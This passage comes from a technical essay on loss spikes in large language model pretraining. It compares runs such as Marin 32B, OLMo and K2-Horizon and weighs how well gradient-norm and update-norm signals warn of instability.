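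This is strong evidence that attention was part of the problem. The run with the rebuilt optimizer state is a rough control, because it also restarted from the 80,000-step checkpoint but kept the old architecture, and it failed. The output logits are a less likely cause, because Marin's run included z-loss. Marin's account doesn't include a curve of the attention logits, so we don't know whether they were growing before the spikes. The team doesn't claim that every large model needs QK-Norm, and notes that Meta seems to have trained larger Llama 3 models without it, perhaps with better-tuned settings.

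The update norm changed first, but limiting the updates directly failed, and the fix that worked was a change to attention. If sharp attention makes the loss very sensitive to the query and key weights, an update of ordinary size can overshoot, and the optimizer then makes larger updates. A norm over the whole network can't show where this starts. Separate update norms for the query and key matrices might have pointed the team to attention before step 80,000.

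### A checkpoint that was already bad

The 375-billion-parameter run in *K2-Horizon* suggests that a fault can be present before it is visible in the loss. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and the run restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and the loss spiked in five of them within the next few steps.

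The engineers then went back further, to step 196,000. The model passed the point where the loss had spiked before without another spike, and did so again in four later restarts from the new checkpoint at step 199,500. If the replays used the same batches, the old checkpoint must have been part of the cause, although its loss was normal. More spikes soon followed. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times, and got past these spikes only after a rollback to step 200,000.

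The automatic monitor works like the one in *K2-V2*. It restarts the run if ten consecutive losses are all above 0.97 and at least one is above 1.2. The developers did not limit restarts from one checkpoint, reasoning that an engineer who sees repeated failures will know to go back to an earlier one.

The developers note that the alarm thresholds need retuning when the loss range shifts, as it did when the training data changed. Loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase, but the new data raised it to 1.10 at the start of the second, and it was still 1.01 after 50,000 steps. With the old thresholds, the first condition would have been met most of the time, so a single noisy step above 1.2 could have triggered a restart.

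The learning-rate schedule seems to affect when spikes occur. In the runs that held the learning rate at its peak, between 43% and 67% of spikes fell in the first 40% of training. In the 0.9-billion-parameter model, whose rate decayed throughout, 91% did. Spikes were similarly concentrated in the earlier *K2-V2*, whose rate also decayed. The developers suspect that a falling rate suppresses late spikes. Fewer spikes towards the end of a run may therefore be weak evidence that the network itself has become more robust.

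### The cases side by side

| Run | What moved first | Suspected cause | Remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, 2022 | No earlier signal given | A batch meeting a particular training state | Go back and skip batches | The same spikes did not recur |
| OPT-175B, 2021–2022 | No earlier signal given | None given | Lower the learning rate and restart, according to *COPUS* | Training finished |
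| OLMo 7B Twin | No earlier signal given | Bad random initialization | None | Always recovered |
| OLMo 70B, 2024 | Slow growth of the gradient norm | Initialization, among other settings | Lower learning rate, larger batch | Failed; the team redesigned the recipe for OLMo 2 |
| LLM360 K2 65B | Gradient norm rose with the loss | None given | Two rollbacks | Returned to normal |
| Marin 32B, 2025 | Update norm, then gradient norm | Attention | QK-Norm | Spikes ended |
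| K2-Horizon 375B, 2026 | Gradient norm, at most ten steps before | Long period at the peak learning rate | 40 rollbacks, plus restarts | Training finished |

### Warnings, false alarms and misses

Only a few of these logs support even a rough count. In the next table, a warning means the signal moved before trouble, a false alarm means it moved but no trouble followed, and a miss means trouble came without the signal moving first.

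| Signal | Warnings | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update norm, Marin 32B | Before every gradient spike, number not given | Not counted | None reported |
| Growing gradient norm, OLMo | Before each blow-up of the 70B model, number not given | At least one, a 7B model that trained well | None reported |
| Gradient norm, K2-Horizon 375B | None more than ten steps ahead | Not counted | Not counted |
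| Loss spike as a sign of lasting damage, six K2-Horizon models | At most 339 | About 977 | At least one temporary drop in test scores |

The last row gives the best numbers. *K2-Horizon* counts a spike when the loss exceeds its recent median by more than five times its usual fluctuation. By this definition, the six models had 1,316 spikes during pretraining, and 977 of them remained in the final runs. If we assume that those 977 did no lasting harm, an alarm on every spike would have been false about three times in four. The other 339 were on branches that the developers discarded, but some of these may also have been harmless, since a rollback removes any minor spikes on the same branch.

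About 20,000 steps into mid-training, a later stage with more selective data, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's score fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro and 15 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but the loss did not spike. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint. The drop may have come from a temporary change in how the model formatted its answers, so it isn't clear evidence of a structural fault. But it shows that measured behaviour can change a lot while the loss curve stays smooth.

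For the update norm, "always preceded" means that there were no misses, but it leaves out the most important number, which is how often the norm jumped and nothing followed. If that happened a hundred times, an alarm on the norm would be of little use. It should be possible to count these false alarms from the public curves for Marin 32B.

### Why the record is hard to generalize from

Seven runs are too few to estimate how often a warning works, and they aren't independent. LLM360 K2 and K2-Horizon come from the same family of projects, and OLMo's team shared advice with Marin's. The numbers also don't transfer easily from one run to another. For example, a gradient norm of 0.4 meant failure for the large OLMo model, while clipping in K2-Horizon's largest run began only at a norm of 1.

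Teams usually settle on a diagnosis after a remedy has worked, or after they have given up. Engineers who have tried several remedies are likely to credit the last one, even if the spikes would have stopped anyway. This is less of a concern in Marin's case, because the other attempts started from the same checkpoint and failed.

Public logs often omit the most useful statistics. The selected charts on the *OLMo-7B-Twin-2T* dashboard include no attention logits or activation norms, so nobody could use them to check whether attention was involved.

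Failed runs are also less likely to become public. A developer has little reason to document a model that nobody will use, and we know about OLMo's failed run mainly because the team was willing to talk about it. Published logs therefore probably overrepresent spikes that runs recovered from, which makes spikes look safer than they are.

Some questions can be answered from public logs, without new training. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon models, for example, were trained on the same batches at every step. If their spikes were unrelated and evenly spread over the 1.1 million steps, we would expect fewer than one of the larger model's 100 spikes to start within ten steps of one of the smaller model's 403. A dozen such matches would be good evidence that certain batches help to set off spikes, even in models of different sizes.
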